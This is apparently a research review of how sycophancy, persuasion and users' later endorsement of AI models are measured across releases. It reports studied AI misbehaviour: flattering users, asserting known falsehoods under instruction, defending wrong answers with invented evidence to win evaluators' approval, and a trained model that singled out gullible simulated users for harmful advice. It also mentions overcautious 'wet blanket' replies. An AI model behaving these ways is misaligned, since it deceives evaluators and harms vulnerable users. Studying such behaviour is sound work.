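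In one prompt, a user claimed to have invented a colour called "Blellow" and wanted to hear that it was a breakthrough. The model called the user a visionary and compared them to Leonardo da Vinci. The answer received the maximum sycophancy score of 5 but still passed, because the prompt contained no harmful request to refuse. In total, 1,658 answers, or 19%, passed despite scoring at least 3 for sycophancy.

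Moving the pass mark would not solve this, because refusal and sycophancy scores measure different things. Keough found that no way of converting the refusal scores into a verdict could explain more than 35% of the variation in sycophancy.

About 0.3% of answers at level 1, the lowest level of sycophancy, failed, compared with 6.3% at level 3. If a fifth of a new release's answers moved from level 1 to level 3, its mean sycophancy score would rise by 0.4 points, as much as the pooled rise from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5. At those failure rates, its pass rate would fall by only 1.2 percentage points.

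### How far to trust the Gemini scores

The main grader was one of the eight models and received the lowest mean score, 1.42, but Keough found no sign that it favoured its own generation. DeepSeek V3 rescored 582 of the answers and was more lenient on average. In the batch that included all three generations, the two graders differed by about half a point for each generation, so leniency towards newer models does not explain the pattern.

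The check against human judgement is much weaker. Five people, including Keough and three family members, rated 73 answers. They showed little agreement about how sycophantic an answer was, and their average ratings correlated at only 0.23 with the grader's. The individual scores are therefore rough. Keough also did not control for answer length, and longer answers tended to have higher sycophancy scores.

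Reusing the same 350 prompts makes the comparison between generations fairer, but the 8,830 answers are therefore not independent. Keough calculates that they carry about as much information as 1,716 independent answers. The differences between generations remained clear in an analysis that allowed for this.

Keough also found that the correlation between sycophancy and untruthfulness rose from 0.30 in generation 2.0 to 0.41 in 2.5 and 0.50 in 3.0, which could matter more for evaluators than the averages. If the increase is real, sycophantic answers have become more likely to contain falsehoods, even though sycophancy is no more common than in 2.0. But the same grader assigned both scores together without checking any facts, and 94% of answers got the top mark for truthfulness. An independent fact-check of the most sycophantic answers would be a better test.

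### OpenAI's published scores

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) directly compares sycophancy in GPT-4o and GPT-5. OpenAI gave each model the same set of messages, which resembled real conversations and could draw out a bad response, then scored the replies for sycophancy, with lower scores being better. The latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145. GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052, which is 64% lower, and its reasoning model scored 0.040.

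Only the first of these declines is between a model and its direct predecessor. OpenAI lists o3 as the predecessor of the GPT-5 reasoning model but gives no sycophancy score for o3. The score of 0.040 could therefore be a large improvement over o3, a small one or none.

OpenAI also found a fall in sycophancy among real users of the fast model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI does not give the underlying rates, so a 69% fall could mean a drop from 10% of replies to about 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%. It also does not report the number of test messages or a margin of error for the sycophancy results. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5, so a low score may partly reflect that the model was trained to do well on the measure.

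Later documents put more weight on related harms. By the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI had added tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot and for replies to users showing signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The safety results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) include these tests but no sycophancy score to compare with the 0.052. OpenAI may still measure sycophancy internally, but readers cannot tell from those results whether the improvement lasted.

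The newer tests are more realistic in one respect, because simulated users hold long conversations that change with the model's replies. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant performed about as well as GPT-5.3 Instant, with no statistically significant decline on emotional reliance. However, the reported figure is the share of replies that comply with policy, so, like Keough's pass rate, it could stay level while permitted flattery increased.

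If OpenAI did publish a new sycophancy score, it would need to retest the older models alongside the new one to make the scores comparable. In its July 2026 document for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that readers should generally not compare its latest safety scores with earlier ones.

### Anthropic's comparisons between Claude models

According to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an online assessment of company announcements, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1 in Petri, its open-source tool for testing models in simulated conversations. Sonnet and Haiku are smaller models than Opus, so only the comparison between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1 separates the effect of a new version from the effect of model size.

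In June 2026, Anthropic described sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" from Sonnet 4.6, but qualified this by mentioning "wet blanket" responses, which may be a sign of overcorrection.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic found slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than in Claude Opus 5, but less than in Mythos 5 or Sonnet 5. The model was also less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It was more willing to follow standing instructions to assert something it knew to be false if it judged the harm to be low.

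That behaviour resembles sycophancy, but the model is deferring to whoever wrote the instructions, who may not be the user. Anthropic's summary gives no separate result for sycophancy, so the overall comparison cannot extend the earlier series. For example, an overall score could improve because a model makes fewer false claims about completing its work, even if it flatters users more.

Anthropic has also measured sycophancy in real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is a single measurement, but repeating it for each release would be valuable.

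If Anthropic reported sycophancy rates across model releases, it would need to report each topic separately. Suppose the rate is 25% in conversations about relationships and 7% in all others. If relationship conversations make up 10% of the total, the overall rate is 8.8%. If their share grows to 30%, the overall rate rises to 12.4% without any change in the model.

### Would a steady rise have been visible?

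These results have no common direction. Conlon and Schwardmann's data show little change across the industry, Gemini became more sycophantic and then recovered, and the two companies' direct comparisons mostly show decreases in sycophancy. The companies' figures are weaker evidence of a long-term trend because each compares only a few models that the company chose.

The apparent trend in sycophancy depends on which releases are compared. Without added instructions, Gemini 2.5 was 39% more sycophantic than 2.0, and Gemini 3.0 was 24% less sycophantic than 2.5, so either comparison alone would be misleading about the whole period. GPT-4o was also an unusually favourable starting point for OpenAI, which had already withdrawn one update of that model for sycophancy. A fall from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is an improvement, but it is weak evidence of a trend over several generations.

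Conlon and Schwardmann's test was the most likely to catch a steady rise because it covered the most models and kept the conditions the same. It would probably have detected a large, industry-wide increase in one-sided advice, but it could have missed an increase that was slow, confined to a single company, or limited to long or personal conversations.

Keough's audit detected a jump in sycophancy within one company, but a slow rise would have been harder to detect. Without added instructions, generation 3.0 scored 0.11 points higher than 2.0. This could be the start of a gradual increase, but Keough found no significant difference between their pooled scores. The audit also ended in January 2026, before many of the year's releases.

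Testing each release only against the previous one can miss a steady rise in sycophancy. Suppose a test can detect differences of five percentage points or more, and each release is two points more sycophantic than the last. After five releases the rate has risen by ten points, but none of the comparisons has detected it. If the developer had also compared each release with the original model, the test would have detected the rise at the third release, when the difference reached six points.

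## Persuasion effect sizes

A persuasion effect size measures how much contact with a model changes people's beliefs or actions compared with a control group, whereas a sycophancy rate describes the model's replies. Most experiments that measure this effect concern political opinions, and changing those is different from getting someone to approve a wrong answer.

### How researchers measure persuasion

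In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement about public policy from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns them to two groups. One talks with a model that argues for the statement, and the other, the control group, does something else, such as chatting with a model about an unrelated subject. Everyone then rates the statement again.

persuasion effect = average final rating after the persuasive conversation − average final rating in the control group

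Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the conversation. The control group is necessary because some people change their rating when they answer the same question twice. Accounting for participants' initial ratings makes the estimate more precise.

Researchers report the result in several units. Suppose ratings follow a bell curve, and the average final rating is 50 in the control group and 60 in the other group. The table shows this effect in four ways for two invented statements, one with ratings fairly close together and one with ratings more spread out. Anyone whose rating is above 50 counts as a supporter.

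| | Ratings close together | Ratings spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation (spread of ratings) | 25 | 35 |
| Difference in average rating | 10 points | 10 points |
| Difference in standard deviations | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Share of supporters | 50% → 66% | 50% → 61% |
| Odds ratio | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The odds are the number of supporters for each non-supporter, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. Researchers use "percentage points" both for a change in average rating and for a change in the share of supporters, although here the average rating changes by 10 points and the share of supporters by 16 or 11.

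Converting between units requires knowing the spread of ratings or assuming a shape for it. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, use a standard formula:

difference in standard deviations = ln(odds ratio) × √3 / π

They use this formula to convert an odds ratio of 1.81 from an earlier study of personalised arguments into 0.33 standard deviations. The formula gives 0.35 for the first statement in the table, instead of the true 0.40, because it assumes a slightly different curve.

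No formula can correct for differences in control groups or topics. Google DeepMind compares its models with flashcards that also argue for one side, so an odds ratio of 1 would mean that a model did no better than the cards, not that it had no effect. Effects also vary by topic. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that Grok 4 increased the share of people taking its side by 18.8 percentage points on college tuition for immigrants and 12.7 on the minimum wage.

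### Model scale and post-training

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether bigger models are more persuasive. Its three experiments involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the control group had no persuasive conversation.

Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the base model was associated with a gain of 1.59 points on the 0–100 scale (95% interval: 1.07 to 2.13). The gain was 1.83 points among open models that the researchers had post-trained in the same way. Among models that companies had post-trained with their own methods, the gain was 0.32 points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

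Post-training probably explains why the trend disappeared. GPT-4o's August 2024 version moved opinions by 8.62 points and its March 2025 version by 11.76, although the two are thought to be the same size. In a direct comparison, the difference was 3.50 points. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.59 points, a developer would need about 160 times as much to get the same gain from scale alone. Anyone who tested persuasion only when a new base model appeared would have missed this increase.

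Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift a person's belief. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This added 2.32 points for open models and raised Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. The average gain for the companies' own models was only 0.63 points. Fine-tuning on 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made no reliable difference.

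Developers can use the same selection method to raise evaluators' approval, so its side effects matter here. Across 466,769 fact-checked claims, the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

In October 2026, Dalmiere and colleagues reported a different result about which kind of training matters. They took a version of Llama 3.1 8B that rarely refuses requests and trained it in three stages: on conspiracy websites, then on persuasive arguments, then on pairs of arguments with the more persuasive one marked. They had 835 people in the United States read texts on ten divisive issues, such as whether to keep the penny. The texts were either neutral or written by GPT-4 or one of the three trained models.

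The second stage, in which the model imitated good arguments, increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over the first. The third, in which it learned from comparisons, added a further 0.03, which was not significant. In the 2025 experiments, by contrast, imitation made no reliable difference, while selection by a reward model helped.

The studies may conflict because their models had different starting points. A model just trained on conspiracy websites may argue badly and have more to gain from good examples. Dalmiere and colleagues caution that their result applies to a model that conspiracy training had already made compliant. Their participants also read texts instead of having conversations, and GPT-4's texts moved people no more than the neutral text did. This surprisingly weak result for GPT-4 is a reason not to generalise from the experiment to chatbots. Both studies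 still found that post-training can change a model's persuasiveness without changing the model's size.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasive recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, were with how persuasive several groups of people were. Participants did not know whether they were talking with a person or a model. The debaters chose the issues and had eight hours of paid preparation. The best persuaders in most groups won prizes of up to £1,000.

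| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Effects are measured in points on a 0–100 scale, relative to a control group that chatted with a model about a neutral topic. The models' advantage came mainly from how much they could write. They averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Limiting the models to human length and speed eliminated their lead over the coached debaters and reduced the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

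Accuracy mattered little to persuasion. Across the groups and models, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had made things up.

In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Among people surveyed again five to ten months after talking about politics, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In one of the 2025 experiments, by contrast, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

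Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied a more natural setting in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

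Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The open conversation looks about 11 times as effective in standard deviations and 21 times as effective in percentage points, though rounding accounts for some of the difference between these ratios.

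Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a persuasive conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) also argues that strong results in studies have not carried over to the real world. This is a good argument about elections, where voters can ignore a chatbot's political arguments, but it is less reassuring about evaluators, who have agreed to read the answer.

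### Comparing one release with the next

Google DeepMind's safety report for Gemini 3 Pro directly compares two releases. The company recruited 610 people in the UK: 421 talked with a model that had a list of manipulative techniques it could use and instructions to win them over to a position, and 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Google DeepMind measured how much people's stated opinions changed and whether they were willing to sign a petition or donate to a related cause, then calculated odds ratios relative to the flashcard group.

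Both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro did significantly better than the flashcards on most measures, but neither came near the company's alert threshold. The two models did not differ significantly from each other, although Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often.

This split between propensity and effect could mean that the extra cues didn't work, or that the study was too small to detect their effect. Suppose each model talked with half of the 421 people, and 40% signed the petition after talking with the older one. About 50% would have had to sign after talking with the newer one for the difference to be statistically significant.

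The company's much larger study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested only Gemini 3 Pro, with participants in the UK, the United States and India. It compared flashcards with a model told to use manipulative techniques and with one given a hidden goal but told not to deceive people or invent information.

The study covered policy, finance and health. In the policy experiments, people could sign a petition or give up some of their bonus. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake bonus money on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two made-up supplements and could give up part of their bonus for a trial.

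The instruction to manipulate made no significant difference to the results on policy, but it made the model significantly better at strengthening people's existing preferences about investments and at reversing their preferences about supplements. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports cue rates only for policy, because the study validated its grader model only on that subject. It therefore can't show whether more frequent cues explain the stronger effects in finance and health.

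Results also differed significantly between Indian participants and British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer who changed the mix of countries between releases could therefore mistake the effect on results for a difference between models. King (2026) reports in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind has published the materials needed to repeat the studies, so outside researchers could use the same tests on later Gemini models.

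Chen and colleagues tested models from four companies in August 2025 and again in November. They compared the share of people who supported a policy with the share in a control group that mostly watched an unrelated video. The August and November figures are not directly comparable because the chatbots argued for different positions. In August, every chatbot argued for the immigration policy and against raising the minimum wage, while in November each argued against whatever view the participant already held. Grok 4's effect on support for raising the minimum wage fell from 12.7 to 10.7 points, although it was the same model.

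Grok 4 was included both times, so it can serve as a common baseline. The table shows how many percentage points ahead of it each company's model was.

| Models (August → November) | Minimum wage, August | Minimum wage, November | Arguing against either policy, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → Sonnet 4.5 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5 | −1.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → Gemini 3 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

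On the minimum wage, all three companies' models gained on Grok 4, but the August chatbots had only argued against raising it. The last column, which includes only arguments against a policy, is closer to that task. There, Claude's and Gemini's leads are almost the same as in August, and only OpenAI's models still show a gain. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that this gain could be due to chance.

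The choice of prompt could also have reversed OpenAI's result. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, scores rose from 17.1 to 20.4 points with a plain instruction to persuade, but fell from 12.7 to 11.0 with an instruction to rely on facts and evidence. Developers should therefore test each release with several prompts and publish every result.

### From political opinions to evaluators' verdicts

A rise in political persuasion would warn of evaluator manipulation only if the same skill helps a model win approval for wrong answers, and there is some reason to think it does. The models that beat the debaters relied on large numbers of factual claims, and their listeners could rarely tell which were false. An evaluator with three minutes to check an answer faces much the same problem. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, the trained model also used invented evidence to defend wrong answers.

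Models can also persuade people on questions that have a correct answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Participants then spent up to five minutes discussing some of the questions with a model assigned to argue for a particular answer. When participants received no feedback on their answers, a model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right, though by the researchers' analysis the two were about equally persuasive. Flattery was the technique most associated with successful persuasion.

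Being misled can improve people's opinion of a model. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. People who heard arguments for a conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative than those who heard arguments against one. If users rated models the same way, training on those ratings would reward the misleading model. However, some participants may simply have enjoyed hearing that a conspiracy was true.

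There are also good reasons to doubt that political persuasion predicts evaluators' verdicts. Changing your mind about a tax in a survey has no consequences, whereas a professional evaluator may lose pay or work by approving a mistake. Evaluators can sometimes look up a fact or run a program, and they may find out later whether they were right. Feedback made a large difference in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, where people followed the accurate model 67% of the time and the inaccurate one only 21%. But paying for accuracy is not enough by itself, since Wen and colleagues' evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and still approved many wrong answers.

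Evaluators may also be more suspicious than ordinary participants. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive on all 60 policy issues tested. And evaluators often judge a single answer, which gives a model less chance to respond to their doubts. In the 2025 experiments, conversations with two of OpenAI's models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message.

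The ranking of models may also change with the task. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had models promote randomly chosen books to shoppers. When a chatbot only listed the promoted books first, 26.8% of people chose one. When it also tried to persuade them, 61.2% did. The five models tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not differ significantly. Chen and colleagues found clearer differences between companies on politics, although they tested earlier models.

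This evidence makes it likely that a persuasive model can mislead evaluators when someone instructs it to. It gives much weaker support for using a model's political persuasion score to predict how evaluators will judge its ordinary answers.

An experiment could settle this by changing political persuasiveness and little else. Researchers would make a second version of a model using a reward model trained only on political conversations, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in 2025. They would confirm that the second version moves political opinions further than the original does. Both versions would then answer the same reading and programming questions, with no instruction to persuade.

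Evaluators would judge the answers under the same conditions as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, and the researchers would compare each version's false approval rate on questions that both versions answered wrongly. To reliably detect a rise from 40% to 45%, they would need about 1,500 independent verdicts on each version's wrong answers. They would also need verdicts on some correct answers.

A higher false approval rate for the second version would show that political persuasion training carries over to evaluators' verdicts. If the rate rose only when the researchers told the model to defend its answers, the skill would carry over but the model would not use it unprompted. If the rate did not rise with or without that instruction, a developer would have little reason to treat political persuasion scores as a warning sign of evaluator manipulation.

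Even a positive result would not show that political persuasion scores can rank different companies' models or successive releases, because these models also differ in knowledge and writing style. Researchers would have to give both tests to perhaps a dozen releases and check whether the ones that changed political opinions most also had the largest number of wrong answers approved.

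## The gap between instant approval and later endorsement

Nobody can calculate an approval gap for advice about taking a job or confronting a sister, because there is no correct answer to check the advice against. The endorsement gap replaces the outside check with the user's own second judgement, made later or with fuller information:

endorsement gap = average rating at the time − average second rating from the same people

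If users rate their conversations 4.2 out of 5 on the day and 3.5 a month later, the gap is 0.7 points. A negative gap means users came to value the conversations more, as they might with blunt advice.

Comparing users' approval of a model with its accuracy does not show whether they will endorse its answers later. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 398 people discuss policy or revise emails with GPT-5.4-mini, which was given one of four sets of instructions. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept disputing its answers, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, against 59.6% for the version with no special instructions. Yet participants found the more accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. They gave these ratings straight after using it, so the ratings don't show whether they later came to appreciate its criticism.

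### Choosing the second judgement

The simplest method is to ask users again after days or weeks, when they have seen how things turned out. By then they may have forgotten the conversation, and good advice sometimes ends badly. Ratings also change for no particular reason. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review decades of research showing that people often have no settled opinion and make one up when surveyed, so they may answer differently next time.

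Random changes in users' ratings mostly cancel out in an average over all users, but not if the tester follows up only the conversations that got a thumbs-up. Some of those ratings were high by chance, so the average of the later ratings would fall even if nobody had really changed their mind. Testers should therefore follow up a random sample of all conversations.

A quicker method is to show users what the assistant left out and ask them to rate the assistant again. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, buyers rated the assistant, learned whether the product met their requirement, then rated the assistant again and chose whether to keep or return the product.

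| | Assistant trained on immediate satisfaction | Assistant trained on ratings that included outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Endorsement gap | 1.09 | −0.02 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely showed a difference that was obvious minutes later. But the purchases were imaginary and each shopper had a definite requirement, so the second rating was close to a factual check. When the advice is about a quarrel, the tester has to decide what the user should learn, and a one-sided selection of facts could turn people against good advice.

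Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that some users who had sent messages drafted by the AI later expressed regret without being asked, in phrases such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". This evidence comes from real decisions, but it misses users who never told Claude about their regret.

Researchers can ask about regret directly in surveys, but the wording matters. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) planned to measure whether people regretted disclosing information to an AI adviser, but someone could regret the disclosure and still be glad of the advice.

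Testers can also ask whether users would choose the same help again. The answers are easy to collect but may only repeat the first impression. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. The question would be more informative if asked after people had acted on the advice.

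### Two releases with the same first rating

Suppose 1,000 people use each of two releases, and both groups give an average rating of 4.2 on the day. A month later, 16% of release A's users and 40% of release B's feel let down. If those users now give a rating of 2 and the rest give 4.5, the average is 4.1 for release A and 3.5 for release B.

If everyone answers the second survey, the averages are 4.1 and 3.5. But people who feel let down often stop using a product and ignore its surveys. Suppose 80% of contented users answer but only 20% of disappointed users do, and both groups gave the same initial ratings.

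| | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on the day | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Rating a month later, all users | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| True endorsement gap | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Share who answer the second survey | 70% | 56% |
| Rating a month later, those who answer | 4.39 | 4.14 |
| Measured endorsement gap | −0.19 | 0.06 |

B's gap has almost vanished, and A's users seem to have come to like it more. The lower response rate for B is a warning sign, and the developer should publish it. It also means the survey has established little. B's true average could be anywhere from 2.8, if the missing 44% of its users had all given the lowest rating, to 4.5, if they had all given the highest. If only 5% were missing, that range would be just 0.2 points wide.

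Researchers can achieve high follow-up rates when they pay people to come back. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, kept about 95% of their participants for a follow-up two to three weeks later. Akbulut and colleagues excluded anyone who missed one of five daily sessions, so their results describe people who were willing to keep talking to the chatbot. A developer should sample from everyone who used the release on the first day, including those who have since left, and pay them to answer.

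### Harm to a small minority

An average of every user's answers can still hide serious harm to a few. Williams and colleagues showed how training could produce this pattern, using language models to play the users. They started with a small, safety-trained Llama model and repeatedly retrained it on the simulated users' ratings. Besides the booking tasks, the conversations covered personal problems, politics, and whether to do something harmful for the first time.

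Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model told a chef who had survived an overdose that a small dose of heroin before a critic's visit was a great idea. It also encouraged a simulated transplant patient to skip their anti-rejection medicine, and the patient did so and reported feeling free.

In those simulations, people who made the harmful choice had a good experience at first, which could raise their later ratings. A second rating the next day would therefore have made the advice look better. The second rating has to be collected after people have had time to experience the consequences.

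Williams and colleagues then changed the conversations about personal problems so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model could see notes on each user's history and character, and it learned to treat the users who rewarded it differently. In one example, a man confessed to shouting at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the model praised him for recognising the harm and offered to help him find the cause. When they described him as gullible, it blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance.

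If that 2% later lowered their ratings by three points and nobody else changed theirs, the average would fall by only 0.06. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the problem, with scores no different from those before training. Developers should therefore also report how many users lowered their rating sharply, say by two points or more, and check what those users have in common. This requires a large survey, since a sample of 1,000 users would include only about 20 from a minority that small.

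Williams and colleagues chose the 2% figure when they designed the experiment, so it is not an estimate of how many real users are this easily swayed. They also wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad advice. Their result is good evidence that training can teach a model to single out such users if they exist and the model can recognise them.

### Advice that people like and may regret

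Real people also give high ratings to advice that could harm their relationships. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

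| Effect of the endorsing reply | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% and −21% | −10% |

Participants nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the source more and were more willing to return to it. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. Participants who believed that an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who believed a person had, but it influenced them just as much.

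The experiments had no neutral reply, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took attempts at neutrality as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic. Participants answered immediately, so the experiments did not measure how many later apologised or wished they had. Conlon and Schwardmann found that not everyone prefers extra flattery with financial and other everyday decisions.

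Ibrahim and colleagues followed people for longer. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot consistently rated their conversations as more helpful and felt more understood, and that feeling grew over time.

But they were less satisfied with their real social lives than people who had the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference was small and on a secondary measure, and they spent no less time with others. Still, a developer who watched only the ratings would have seen nothing wrong. People rated each new conversation, so the ratings don't measure whether they still endorsed the first week's advice by the third week.

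### When the model has shaped the later judgement

The endorsement gap relies on the user's later judgement, which a month of conversations with the model may have changed. Someone who hears from it every day that their family is unreasonable may cut off contact and then endorse the advice that led to it. Their second rating would be as high as the first, so the gap would be zero.

In two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people said whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it again, including those who had asked for a person. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations with an AI shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations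 turned personal.

These people may have changed their minds because they learned from experience that AI support was better than they expected, which is not a sign of manipulation. Sharma and colleagues offer a way to distinguish such learning from manipulation. They separate passing preferences from values, the deeper principles that guide a person across many situations, and count an interaction as harmful if it leads someone to judge or act against their values. But a person's values are seldom visible in a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm.

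The endorsement gap is still useful despite this objection. Training on approval rewards influence that makes users think better of a model, so any influence on their judgment will usually make the gap look smaller than it should. A large gap is therefore still a warning, but a small one gives limited reassurance. Testers can make a small gap more informative in three ways.

Testers can base the later judgement on facts that the model could not influence. Liang and colleagues show mathematically that feedback based on outcomes generally reduces the reward for raising false hopes. This holds even if a model simulates the outcomes, as long as the simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant told the user. For example, a user who received advice about a quarrel could read the other person's account before rating the advice again. The new facts can correct a false belief, but a user whose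 values have shifted may still approve after seeing all of them.

Testers can randomly assign people to use the release being tested, a different release, or no assistant, then ask everyone to judge the same advice with the same information. If 70% of those who used the tested release for a month endorse the advice and only 50% of the others do, using that release has changed how people judge, though the comparison doesn't show which group judges better.

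A comparison group also guards against misreading a single figure. Luettgau and colleagues found that 75.6% of people who discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o later said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of a control group who had only chatted about their hobbies. The advice on personal problems brought no lasting gain in well-being over the hobby chats.

Before people start using an assistant, testers can ask them what kinds of influence they would welcome, such as pressure to give up smoking or frank criticism of their work. Testers can then compare the assistant's behaviour with those answers, which the assistant could not have shaped. These answers may differ from what people reward in practice. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI, yet participants in their own study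 were less satisfied with the assistant that put accuracy first.

People cannot foresee everything they will need, so an earlier opinion isn't automatically wiser than a later one. Somebody who asks for blunt criticism in January may have good reason to want comfort in March, after a bereavement. If the two judgements conflict, the tester should ask what changed before blaming the model.

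## Signals from deployed assistants

Follow-up surveys take weeks, but ordinary use produces data from the first day of a release. A company that runs an assistant can count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, compare two models in an A/B test, record how often people come back, and have a grader model label samples of conversations. Outsiders can test a model themselves and read users' complaints, but they see almost none of the company's data unless it publishes them.

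Ratings, A/B preferences and return visits all rise when a model becomes more useful, but they can also rise when it becomes better at pleasing people. OpenAI regards return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. But in a month-long study that OpenAI ran with MIT, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although this may be because unhappy people use chatbots more. Return visits are also a commercial target, which makes it harder to treat an increase as bad news. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT circulated a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

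Labels are more promising because a grader model can look for flattery or false claims whether or not the user liked them.

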